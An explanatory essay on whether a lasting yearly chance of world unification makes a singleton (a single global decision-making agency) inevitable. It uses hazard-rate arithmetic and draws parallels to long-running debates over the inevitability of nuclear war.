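# Does a lasting chance of world unification make a singleton inevitable?

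## What does the argument say?

*What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. No singleton has existed, since every empire has had neighbours it did not rule. But there is a simple argument from probability that one will almost certainly come. Suppose that the world has at least some small, fixed chance of unifying each year, and that unification is irreversible. Then the chance that the world is still divided shrinks every year, and over a long enough time it falls to almost nothing.

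The argument depends only on its assumptions about the yearly chance of unification and about irreversibility, not on any theory of how the world would unify or who would unify it. Its terms therefore need careful definition.

### Singletons, multipolar worlds and hazards

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else had the strength to thwart could qualify. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and everyone who held them would also make up an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could do the same if it required its followers to favour one another, so that outsiders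 gained by joining, and if it was strict enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. A singleton may contain any number of groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

The definition also excludes some world governments. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies, or alien civilisations within reach, lay outside its control. A world government that a determined province could break up would not qualify either, because it would lack the power to prevent threats to itself. Requiring more security makes it easier to believe that a singleton would last, but harder to believe that one has a real chance of forming in any given year. A weak world federation might be fairly likely within a few centuries and still fall short of the definition. Anyone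 who estimates the chance of unification with the weak federation in mind, and then claims permanence for an unassailable world power, is talking about two different things.

A multipolar world has several independent powers, none of which can dictate to the rest. Today's world is multipolar, and future worlds could be too. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes a multipolar future among AI systems, in which treaties or other outside factors halt their improvement before any of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. The paper still does not rule out a later singleton, which could result from a change in the balance of power or a shock such as terrorism. The probabilistic argument extends this to multipolar worlds in general, where the balance will probably hold in any given year but has a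 small chance of giving way to a singleton.

That small chance is the formation hazard, the probability that a singleton forms in a given period if none exists at its start. Statisticians use "hazard" in the same way for the chance that a machine fails this year, given that it has worked until now. An absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave, such as extinction for a species.

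### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. In every period that begins without a singleton, the formation hazard is at least some fixed positive number, which may be very small.
2. A singleton, once formed, never ends.
3. The number of periods is very large compared with the wait that this hazard implies.
4. Therefore the world will almost certainly end up as a singleton, and stay one.

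Here, "almost certainly" means that the probability of a singleton having formed approaches one as the number of periods grows without limit. The world could conceivably stay divided for ever, just as a coin could land tails for ever, but the probability of either is zero.

A lasting chance of unification and a long time are enough to show that a singleton will form at some date, but not that one will exist at any particular later date, because the world might unify, fall apart and unify again. Concluding that there will always be a singleton from some point on requires the further assumption that singletons never end. In probability terms, this assumption makes the singleton an absorbing state. Whether any real institution could be so durable is a large, separate question.

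Few writers say without qualification that a singleton would be permanent, but *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts scenarios for the rise of advanced AI, does: "Multipolar situations can become singletons, but singletons are always stable." It argues that an established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress any agent of similar power. Yet it also lists a stable multipolar world among the possible outcomes, and allows that a singleton might be infeasible or too expensive. So it accepts that a singleton would last without accepting that one must eventually form. The argument for inevitability has to get that second point from the premise about the formation hazard, which is a different kind of claim, about every future year in which the world remains divided.

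Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), describes a similar asymmetry in whether societies choose to make their own character permanent. A society that rejects permanence can reconsider later, but one that embraces it for only a few years may make that decision last indefinitely. Permanence could therefore come about without anyone being especially keen on it. Karnofsky offers the point as a weak spot in a longer case and says he is far from confident in this line of thinking.

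### The arithmetic

In the simplest case, the hazard, *p*, is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year without a singleton is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is above zero, this chance approaches zero as *n* grows, and the chance that a singleton has formed by year *n*, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, approaches one.

If a singleton has a constant chance *p* of forming each year, the average wait is about 1/*p* years. The chance that one has formed reaches 50% after *n* years, where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1/2. When *p* is small, this takes about 0.69/*p* years, and reaching 95% takes about 3/*p* years.

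| Hazard per year | Average wait | Chance passes 50% after | Chance passes 95% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 69 years | 298 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 693 years | 2,994 years |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | about 69,000 years | about 300,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | about 69 million years | about 300 million years |

If the chance of unification is 0.1% a year, a singleton is more likely than not within seven centuries and 95% likely within three thousand years. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.001% makes these periods a hundred times longer. The argument is attractive because, if time is unlimited, people whose estimates of the yearly chance differ by a factor of a hundred can still agree that a singleton will eventually form, even though they expect it at different times.

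The average wait is a poor guide to any single history because possible waits vary so widely. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the average wait is 1,000 years, but a world has about a 37% chance of still being divided after that time. If the hazard is constant, a world that has stayed divided for ten thousand years still has an average wait of 1,000 years ahead of it, the same as a world just starting out.

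The same calculation appears in the study of extinction. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) apply it to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible social collapse this century. If the risk stays at that level, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, so the risk over a thousand years is about 84%. Jebari and Adler expect the risk to fall, however, because they think the world is likely to develop common institutions that reduce it. Someone who doubts that a singleton is inevitable can similarly argue that the chance of unification will fall over time.

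### Why a floor is enough

The chance of world unification surely varies from year to year. It presumably rose and fell with the fortunes of Napoleon and Hitler, and it must depend on weapons, trade and ideas. The argument allows for this variation, because it requires only that the yearly chance never fall below some fixed level above zero.

If *h*₁ is the hazard in the first year, *h*₂ is the hazard in the second year given that no singleton formed in the first, and so on, then the chance of still having no singleton after *n* years is the product (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ). If no hazard is ever smaller than some positive number *f*, each factor is at most 1 − *f*, so the product is at most (1 − *f*)^*n*. This upper limit is the constant-hazard formula again, and years with hazards above *f* make a singleton likely to form sooner.

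Crises can make a singleton likely much sooner. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, both grew out of world wars. Suppose the annual chance of a singleton forming is 0.01% in ninety-nine ordinary years of each century and 5% in one year of crisis. The floor of 0.01% guarantees only that the cumulative chance passes 50% within about 6,900 years. With the crises included, it passes 50% in between 1,100 and 1,200 years, because most of the chance comes from the crisis years.

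The years need not be independent either. A failed bid for world conquest might put every other power on guard for generations and make the next bid less likely to succeed. A half-successful federation might make the next attempt easier. Each hazard in the product is the chance of unification that year given everything that has happened before, so the formula already accounts for such effects. They can defeat the argument only if they push the hazard below the floor and keep it there. That might happen if the world entered some other permanent condition from which unification was impossible.

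An event can be certain to happen eventually even if its hazard has no floor. Schock (2025), in *Inevitable Actualization*, states the general principle that an event is certain to occur in an endless series of trials if its chances across all the trials add up to infinity. The principle limits how far the trials may depend on one another and makes an exception for absorbing states. The sum is infinite if the hazard is constant or has a floor. If the hazard falls towards zero, the sum is infinite only if it falls slowly enough.

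It also matters what kind of probability the hazard is. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human), could make institutions last for millions of years. They use a helpful standard, judging stability by the forecast that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Such an observer would still treat the weather as random, but would know how civilisations generally behave.

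This difference matters a great deal for the singleton argument. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true hazard is 0.2% every year and that unification is impossible. Averaging the two gives a 0.1% chance of unification this year, the same figure as in the table. But the long-run probability only climbs towards 50%, because in half of the cases unification never happens. A small chance that comes from doubt about whether the world can unify at all is therefore not a floor. The premise requires a real and recurring possibility, which is a much stronger claim than "we cannot rule it out".

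### How long is "eventually"?

The limit of endless time is a mathematical convenience. Any actual civilisation has finite time ahead of it, so the probability of a singleton never quite reaches one. That probability depends on the hazard multiplied by the number of years available. It is about 95% when the product is 3, 63% when it is 1, and a little under 10% when it is 0.1.

The period could be extremely long. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues allow a few billion years before the Sun's expansion makes life here impossible, and think that life in space could plausibly survive for trillions. The argument works with any of these figures. Over 100 million years, a yearly chance of three in 100 million is enough to make a singleton 95%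 likely. Over three billion years, one in a billion is enough. It would take great confidence to say that the average yearly chance of unification is lower than that, unless something has made unification practically impossible.

The same reasoning implies very little on the timescale of ordinary politics. A hazard of 0.001% a year makes a singleton almost inevitable over a million years, but gives it only a 1% chance in the next thousand years and a 0.1% chance in the next hundred. For a 95% chance, the hazard would have to be about 0.3% a year over a thousand years, or about 3% a year over a century. Someone can therefore accept every premise and still think that neither they nor their distant descendants will see a singleton. The time available for unification also shrinks if civilisation ends early, because habitable years do not count once humanity and any successors are gone.

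The total hazard may depend on the number of occasions on which power could shift rather than on the number of calendar years, and these occasions could come faster than they do now. Karnofsky notes that if minds running on computers think much faster than humans do, a great deal of "time" could go by before this century is over. Finnveden and colleagues reason that wars and major shifts of power stem largely from social processes and technical progress, both of which faster thinking would accelerate, so biological humans might see a lot of turmoil in a single year. On that view, a thousand years' worth of opportunities could fit into a much shorter period. The yearly hazard would then be higher, and the argument might need fewer calendar years than it seems to.

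### Who has made the argument

Much of the reasoning has been published, though mostly about something slightly different from singletons. The closest statement is in a section of *AGI and Lock-in* on how likely lasting stability is. Finnveden and colleagues write that if a society has a fixed probability of entering a stable state every year, we should expect it to end up in one over a long enough period. They call this a solid reason to think that society will eventually stabilise some of its features.

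Finnveden and colleagues add a remark about what happens if no stable state is reached. Suppose that many stable states now seem reasonably likely, and that one day all of them become permanently very unlikely. It is then settled that the world will not enter any of those states. They count this as a kind of lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is far less uncertain than before. This makes their conclusion very hard to avoid, because permanently losing the chance of entering those states also counts as a form of stabilisation. The singleton argument has no such support. If the chance of a singleton vanishes for good, the result may well be a stable world, but a divided one. The step from "some stable state" to "a singleton" therefore needs a separate argument. Finnveden and colleagues do not attempt one, and most of their study concerns what would be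 feasible rather than what is likely.

Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, illustrates the same idea with a hole on a golf course. He asks whether a civilisation might one day stop its goals from drifting, except where the change is desirable according to those goals. He compares this condition to the hole. A ball that moves at random for long enough might fall in, and it then stays there until an outside force knocks it out or somebody destroys the course. Tomasik adds that the ball may never fall in, or may come out again easily. Those doubts correspond to the two main assumptions of the singleton argument, that the chance of entry persists and that nothing leads back out. He leans towards thinking that preserving goals is hard. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that small chances of failure compound too, so an AI that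 rewrites itself a billion times without proving each change correct is practically sure to go wrong. By the same reasoning, a singleton with a small but constant yearly chance of collapse would be practically sure to collapse eventually.

MacAskill prefers to compare history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. He uses this comparison, and another of a ball rolling over hills until it comes to rest in a valley, to answer people who infer from the constant upheaval of the past that upheaval will continue for ever. The roulette wheel answers them well, but it illustrates the singleton argument less aptly than the golf ball does, because a roulette ball stops when friction has used up its energy. MacAskill does think that something similar is happening to history, and gives reasons to expect the main sources of upheaval,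 such as the deaths of rulers and the arrival of new technologies, to disappear, but that is a claim about particular causes. The golf ball needs only a hole, a great deal of random movement and enough time, which are the ingredients of the argument from a lasting hazard. A roulette wheel also has many slots, and the comparison gives no reason to expect the ball to settle in the one that represents a singleton.

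In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom, who supplied the concept, proposes the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. He also says that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. But he never combines a recurring chance with permanence to conclude that a singleton is nearly certain, which is a much stronger claim than his own.

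Bostrom does apply the reasoning of the singleton argument in another paper, *The Future of Humanity*, to a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers. He argues that if each period brings some chance that the cycle ends, either in extinction or in a breakthrough to a radically more advanced condition, then it will end with probability one, unless that chance falls to zero quickly enough. It follows only that the cycle will end, not which of the two outcomes will end it.

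### No trend required

Bostrom's own case for the singleton hypothesis begins with a historical trend. Humans have lived in larger and larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and have more recently added regional alliances and international bodies. If this trend continues far enough, it ends in a single unit.

An old objection to such extrapolation is that a trend can stop or reverse for reasons that those living through it cannot see. Tomasik illustrates this with a story about a small mammal living 50 million years ago. It studies its ancestors, finds that tails have been getting longer ever since the dinosaurs died out, and concludes that they will keep getting longer indefinitely. Tomasik is discussing the growth of human compassion, but the objection applies equally to the growth of states.

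The argument from a lasting hazard does not have this weakness. It would apply even if political units had kept the same average size for ten thousand years, or were getting smaller, provided that some path to unification stayed open in every period. But it gives no idea of how fast unification might come or what form it might take, while a trend gives at least a rough idea of both. Historians can also document the long growth of states, whereas the claim that the hazard will stay above a floor for all future time concerns periods that nobody has observed.

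It differs just as much from theories that name a force driving the world together. Jebari and Adler review several from the study of international relations. In the best known, Alexander Wendt argues that a world state, with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, is inevitable. He says that people and states want others to recognise them as equals and will struggle until they get that recognition. Unequal recognition is unstable, in his view, and only a world state can make recognition an enforceable right. He guesses that this will take about 200 years. A constant hazard of 0.5% a year would give the same average wait, but the resemblance is superficial. In Wendt's theory each stage prepares the next, so a world state should become more likely with each stage, and evidence that states can live indefinitely without mutual recognition would undermine the theory. That evidence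 would do little damage to the argument from a lasting hazard, which doesn't depend on motives. A century in which large states broke up and alliances dissolved would also be strong evidence against Bostrom's extrapolation, but it would hardly weaken the hazard argument unless it gave some reason to think that the chance of unification was disappearing for good.

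## What happens if the yearly chance of unification falls over time?

If the yearly chance of unification never drops below some fixed level above zero, a singleton is certain to form eventually. But the chance might keep falling toward zero. A singleton might then still be certain, or it might be very unlikely, depending on how fast the chance falls.

Whether a singleton is certain to form depends on the total hazard, which is the sum of the formation hazards of all future years. If the total is infinite, a singleton will form with probability one. If it is finite, the world has a real chance of staying divided for ever.

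### Why the sum decides the matter

The chance that the world stays multipolar forever is the product of the terms (1 − *h*ₜ) over all future years, where *h*ₜ is the hazard in year *t*. The test assumes that every hazard is below 1, because a hazard of 1 in any year would make unification certain. Each term is then above zero, and so is the product over any finite number of years. But the product of infinitely many positive numbers can still be zero, as with ½ × ½ × ½ …

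Suppose that the total hazard is infinite. For any hazard *h*, 1 − *h* is at most *e*^(−*h*), where *e* is the constant 2.718…. With a hazard of 0.1, for example, the two numbers are 0.9 and about 0.905. Multiplying powers of *e* adds their exponents, so the chance that the world is still divided after *n* years is at most *e*^(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)). Because the total hazard is infinite, this upper bound falls to zero as *n* grows, and so does the chance of continued division.

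If the hazards have a finite total, there is a positive chance that the world stays divided for ever. Since (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 1 − *a* − *b* + *ab*, the product of two terms is at least 1 minus the sum of their hazards, and the same is true of any number of terms. Because the total is finite, the hazards after some year add up to less than one half. A world that is still divided in that year has at least an even chance of staying divided for ever. The chance of still being divided in that year is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive terms. The chance of permanent division is therefore the product of two positive numbers.

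The same inequalities imply that if the total hazard is *H*, the chance that a singleton ever forms is at least 1 − *e*^(−*H*) and at most *H*. A total of 0.1 puts that chance between 9.5% and 10%, while a total of 3 puts it at 95% or more. So if the total is finite, a singleton is not certain, but it can still be very likely.

This result is closely related to the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which concerns an infinite sequence of events, each with its own probability. If the probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen. To apply the lemma here, imagine an independent lottery draw every year with a chance *h*ₜ of winning, and suppose that a singleton forms at the first win. If the yearly chances have an infinite sum, then with probability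 one a singleton eventually forms. If the sum is finite, there may never be a win, and the chance of that is the product of (1 − *h*ₜ) over all years.

Events in real history depend on earlier events, but a later version of the lemma does not require independence. It uses probabilities conditional on the past, as the hazards already are. Their total may be infinite in some possible histories and finite in others, for instance if one war leaves the great powers permanently harder to conquer and another does not.

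### Two falling hazards compared

Suppose that the chance of unification is 1/2 in the first period, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance that the world stays divided throughout is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, in which each numerator cancels the denominator before it. After the period in which the chance of unification is 1/*N*, the product is also 1/*N*. It tends to zero as *N* grows, so a singleton is certain even though the chance of unification in each period also tends to zero.

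Now suppose the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the squares of the earlier ones. Each term in the product has the form 1 − 1/*k*², which equals (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/*k*². Nearly all the factors cancel again, and the product up to the hazard 1/*N*² is (*N* + 1)/(2*N*). As *N* grows, this approaches one half, so a world with these hazards has an even chance of never unifying.

| Periods elapsed | Chance of still being divided: hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Chance of still being divided: hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … |
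|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The difference comes from how fast the hazard falls, not from the higher starting hazard of 1/2. Suppose two worlds skip the early, high-hazard periods and begin at the thousandth term, with hazards of 1/1,001 and 1/1,001². The world whose hazard falls like 1/*k* is still certain to unify, though it will probably take at least a thousand periods. The world whose hazard falls like 1/*k*² has only about a 0.1% chance of ever unifying.

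The outcome depends on how fast the hazard falls relative to its own size. Around the hundredth term, the 1/*k* hazard falls by about 1% of its current value per period, and the 1/*k*² hazard by about 2%. Both rates of decline slow over time, but the second stays about twice the first. Because this modest difference persists forever, eventual unification is certain under the 1/*k* hazard but has only a 50% chance under the 1/*k*² hazard.

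### A hazard that starts at 1%

If the hazard starts at *p* and falls by a constant fraction *r* each year, the yearly hazards form a geometric series. Their sum is *p*/*r*, which is finite for any *r* above zero. The table uses a starting hazard of 1% a year.

| Yearly fall in the hazard | Total hazard | Chance that a singleton ever forms |
|---|---|---|
| none | infinite | 100% |
| 0.1% of itself | 10 | over 99.99% |
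| 1% of itself | 1 | about 63% |
| 10% of itself | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 50% of itself | 0.02 | about 2% |

If the yearly chance of unification falls by 0.1% a year, permanent division is possible in principle, but its probability is less than one in 20,000, so a singleton is still almost certain. If the yearly chance falls by 10% a year, even this weaker conclusion fails.

If the yearly chance of unification falls steadily, a long period of division suggests that the world will stay divided, which isn't the case if the chance is constant. Suppose the chance starts at 1% and falls by 1% of itself each year. After 500 years, the chances for all remaining years add up to less than 0.7%. If such a world doesn't unify in its first few centuries, it probably never will.

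### The same dispute over nuclear war

People have argued for decades about whether a small recurring chance makes an event inevitable, especially in the case of nuclear war. Joseph Nye, a political scientist, traces the dispute in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, declared in 1960 that nuclear war within ten years was a mathematical certainty. Helen Caldicott and other campaigners for a nuclear freeze made similar claims in the 1980s. In the preface to *Atomic Obsession* (2009), the political scientist Mueller lists a 1960 "certainty" that several weapons would go off within ten years among the many nuclear fears that never came true. But a failed ten-year forecast is only weak evidence against the claim that nuclear war is inevitable in the long run, because at a 1% chance each year, there is about a 90%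 chance of a decade without one.

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer and one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, gave the long-run claim an explicit mathematical form in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985). He describes a world with two possible states, armed defence and global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could move in both directions, entering global war in 1914 and 1939 and leaving it in 1918 and 1945. Now that nuclear weapons exist, he argues, prudence requires us to assume that nobody comes back from global war, which makes it an absorbing state. He compares relying on deterrence to playing endless Russian roulette, in which adding chambers to the gun only prolongs the game.

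Hellman writes that global war is inevitable however small its probability, "so long as it stays bigger than zero", and adds that it does not matter whether the probability varies with time. With "singleton" in place of "global war", this is the argument from a lasting hazard, and it has the same strengths. It also contains a mistake that is easy to carry over. Hellman is right if the probability is constant, but if it varies, the hazards must add up to infinity, and staying above zero does not ensure that. For example, the hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on all stay above zero, yet they leave a 1/2 chance that the event never happens.

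Nye reports a popular version of the same mistake, that even if we cut the risk in half every year, we can never get to zero. The yearly risk never reaches zero, but if it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total for all time is 2%. Nye also quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and each later year's chance is 80% of the one before, the chance for all time is 5%. This is again the sum of a geometric series, 0.01 divided by 0.2.

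Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) worked out the general case in *The Probability of Nuclear War*. They assume a yearly probability of war that starts at some value and falls by a reduction factor each year. If that factor is constant, the eventual probability of war is below 1, whatever the starting probability. The eventual probability goes to 1 if there is no reduction, or if the reduction weakens at a constant rate, so that each year's proportional cut is smaller than the last. They compare the effects of both quantities and emphasise how important the reduction factor is.

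Their result shows that a singleton can be certain to form eventually even if the yearly chance of unification keeps falling, provided the percentage cuts shrink fast enough. Suppose the chance starts at 1% and falls by 10% of its value in the first year, 9% in the second, and 8.1% in the third, with each percentage cut nine-tenths as large as the one before. The cuts become negligible so quickly that the yearly chance never falls below about 0.36%, and this floor makes a singleton certain eventually. At 0.36% a year, the chance that one has formed passes 50% in less than two centuries.

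Efforts to keep the world divided can still succeed if they bring smaller and smaller returns, as long as the returns do not shrink too quickly. If the yearly chances of unification are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, each proportional cut is smaller than the last, but the cuts shrink slowly enough that the chances add up to a finite total.

Nye objects to the inevitability argument on the grounds that the yearly chances are not independent. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and he compares human affairs to loaded dice. This is a fair objection to treating the years as coin flips, but a generation of caution after each crisis does not make the sum of the yearly chances finite. Even a single permanent lesson only lowers the yearly chance to a new constant level. For the sum to be finite, the lessons would have to keep coming,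 each reducing the remaining danger.

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) puts the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war at around 1%, with a range from about 0.3% to 3%. He excludes 10% because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years of mutual deterrence, and he finds 0.1% too low given the record of crises and accidents. He acknowledges that the risk has varied greatly over time, but he prefers to assume a constant rate for the future because nobody can tell when the next crisis will come. That assumption is sensible for judging whether current policy is acceptable over the next few decades. It cannot support a claim about all future time, because it rests on ignorance of how the risk will change rather than on evidence that the risk will stay the same.

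People still often reason as if a yearly risk were constant. According to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*, the physicist David Gross told a recent conference that the yearly risk of nuclear war had risen from 1% to about 2%, giving humanity a "half-life" of around 35 years. A half-life is a property of radioactive atoms, whose chance of decay never changes, but Gross's own figures imply that the chance of war does change.

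### Things that last longer the older they are

Many things seem less likely to end the longer they have lasted, a pattern called the Lindy effect. For example, a book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that came out three years ago. If a multipolar world follows the same pattern, then the longer it has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. This seems to be a reason to doubt that a singleton is inevitable.

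Under the standard mathematical form of the Lindy effect, however, a singleton is still inevitable. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, examines a version in which something always has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Something of age *t*₀ then has a 1/3 chance of surviving beyond age 3*t*₀, a 1/4 chance of surviving beyond 4*t*₀, and so on towards zero. This pattern comes from a hazard of 1 divided by the age. More generally, mathematician John D. Cook's blog post *The Lindy effect* (2012) notes that lifetimes of this family have a hazard of *c*/*t*, where *c* is a constant and *t* is the age. This hazard is the continuous-time version of the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 …, and its total over time is infinite for every positive *c*.

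If the yearly hazard of unification is *c* divided by the world's age, a singleton is certain, but the wait may be enormous. When *c* is 1, the average wait is infinite, because a few worlds stay divided for so long that they pull the average up without limit. When *c* is much smaller than 1, even the typical wait is extremely long. For example, a divided world that is 10,000 years old and has a *c* of 0.01 has only about a 12% chance of forming a singleton over the next three billion years. A hazard that starts at 1% and falls by 1% of itself each year gives a 63% chance in total, nearly all of it in the first five centuries. Although the first hazard has an infinite total, its cumulative chance of producing a singleton would take more than 10^47 years to overtake the second's.

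Ord considers hazards that follow a power of time, *kt*^*β*. If *β* is −1 or higher, the total hazard over all time is infinite. If *β* is even slightly below −1, so that the hazard falls faster than *c*/*t*, the total is finite and the division of the world has some chance of lasting for ever. Ord points out that the standard definition of a hazard rate excludes this possibility, because statisticians assume that every lifetime ends. That assumption is harmless for light bulbs and patients, but anyone who applies a formula from survival analysis to the division of the world has assumed from the outset that the division will end.

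A hazard can also appear to fall when it is constant. Ord explains this with an urn problem from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. An urn holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, and the first *n* draws were all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(*n* + 2). This chance is 1/2 before any draw, then 1/3, then 1/4, the same series as before. It falls because the observer has gathered evidence that black balls are rare, even though the urn's contents haven't changed. In the same way, our estimate of the yearly chance of unification should fall with each century that passes without unification, even if the real chance stays the same. A falling estimate is therefore no evidence that the world is becoming harder to unify. If the real chance is constant and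 above zero, a singleton remains certain.

The exception is a constant chance of exactly zero. Laplace's calculation treats zero as one of infinitely many possible values and gives it no probability of its own. Suppose someone instead thinks it equally likely that unification is impossible and that it has a 0.2% chance each year. Their estimate of the yearly chance falls from 0.1% to about 0.024% after a thousand years of division, because those years are evidence that unification is impossible. The estimate then shrinks so fast that its sum over all future years is finite. Real doubt about whether unification is possible at all therefore gives the estimated hazard a finite total.

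The Lindy pattern also shows that an event can be certain even if its yearly chance keeps falling. Ord uses "existential security" for a state in which the risk to humanity's survival and potential is low and stays low. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, says that the yearly risk must either trend downwards indefinitely or be extremely low and roughly stable. But a yearly risk of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … trends downwards indefinitely and still makes disaster certain. Aird's one-sentence definition avoids this problem because it requires the total risk across all time to be low. The equivalent for unification would be a world order whose total formation hazard is low.

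### Is there always a floor?

Defenders of the singleton argument can reply that the mathematics is correct but irrelevant in practice, because the yearly chance of unification could never shrink towards zero. In their view, there will always be accidents, ambitious leaders and new ideologies, and any of them could unify the world, though the chance might be tiny in a quiet century.

The most detailed version of this reply again comes from the nuclear debate. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman lists things that could start a war on any given day. One of the forty or so conflicts then under way might escalate, or a group handling a crisis might talk itself into a rash decision. Someone responsible for the weapons might be drunk, or terrorists might build a bomb. Equipment might also fail. He reports 3,703 low-level false alerts in the United States in 1979 and the first half of 1980, one of which lasted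 six minutes before anyone found the error. He thinks the same logic would apply even if every weapon were abolished, because people would still know how to make new ones.

Such a list makes it plausible that the chance is above zero on every future day. A floor is a stronger condition, because it requires the chance to stay above one fixed positive number. The terms of the series 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … are all above zero, but they have no floor and their total is finite. Hellman's advice also fits poorly with a permanent floor. He wants people to work on each of the small probabilities in turn, and if they can keep reducing all of them, the total may be finite.

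The reply is weaker for singletons than for nuclear war, because a singleton is much harder to produce by mistake. A faulty warning system could start a nuclear war within minutes, but no malfunction that brief could give one agency control of the world and the power to defeat every later challenge. An accident can create an opportunity, for instance by destroying all the great powers except one, but somebody must then take it and succeed. The hazard of unification by conquest is the chance that someone makes a serious bid multiplied by the chance that the bid succeeds. The ambition in human nature may well keep the chance of a bid above some minimum, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum chance of success.

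Suppose that someone makes a serious bid for world power once a century, for ever. Whether a singleton is certain then depends on how the chance of success changes over time. If each bid has a 10% chance, a singleton is certain. If the chance starts at 10% and halves with each bid, because the other powers learn to resist, the chance that any bid ever succeeds is only about 19%. If it falls more slowly, to 5% on the second bid, 3.3% on the third, 2.5% on the fourth and so on, a singleton is again certain eventually, but even after a thousand bids, or 100,000 years, it is only slightly more likely than not that one has succeeded.

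New ideologies are a better reason to think the yearly chance has a floor. A shared moral code can count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, and it can spread without military conquest, so military resistance does not rule out this kind of unification. Nobody can predict which doctrines people will invent over the next million years. But a doctrine would have to win over practically everyone and bind them tightly enough to act as one agency, and our inability to predict new doctrines does not by itself show that the chance of this stays above a fixed level. A population that has seen many universal creeds come and go might become steadily harder to convert.

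A better defence assumes a lasting chance that the safeguards against unification fail, rather than a floor on the chance of unification itself. Whatever keeps the hazard falling, whether treaties, weapons or habits of mind, can break down. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 10% of itself each year, which alone gives a 9.5% chance of a singleton. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.1% chance that the safeguards collapse, which returns the hazard to 1% and restarts the decline. The world then goes through one such cycle every thousand years on average, with a chance of unifying of a little over 9% each time. A singleton is again certain eventually, and becomes more likely than not after roughly 7,000 years. This is true even though the hazard has no floor and can fall as low as you like between breakdowns, because the chance of another breakdown never goes away.

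Anyone who expects the yearly chance of unification to fade away faces a serious difficulty, because the safeguards against unification could themselves break down. Even small yearly chances of a breakdown compound, so a sceptic must explain why the safeguards would not fail sooner or later. One possible answer is that the chance of a breakdown also falls, fast enough that the yearly chances add up to a finite total. Another is that the world reaches a condition from which neither a breakdown nor unification is possible.

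### What each side has to show

The defender must show that the total hazard is infinite to establish that a singleton is certain, given endless time. A floor under the hazard is enough, as is a hazard that falls no faster than *c*/*t* or an endless series of relapses into danger. To establish that a singleton is nearly certain within the time a civilisation really has, the defender must show that the hazards over that time add up to about 3 or more. Neither condition implies the other. In the example above, a hazard of 0.01 divided by age has an infinite total but adds up to only about 0.13 over three billion years. A hazard that starts at 1% and falls by 0.1% of itself each year has a total of 10, which is finite but well above 3.

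A sceptic must show that the yearly chance of unification will keep falling fast enough. Evidence that it has halved over the last century is not sufficient. A sceptic who thinks a singleton unlikely, rather than merely uncertain, must also show that the sum of the yearly chances is small. The literature on extinction offers reasons why a risk might decline indefinitely. *What is existential security?* suggests that there may be only a limited stock of new man-made risks, and that technology may reach a ceiling after which no new ones appear. If the number of new ways to unify the world were also limited, the hazard from new inventions would eventually stop, but the sceptic would have to show that the hazard from old ones fades too.

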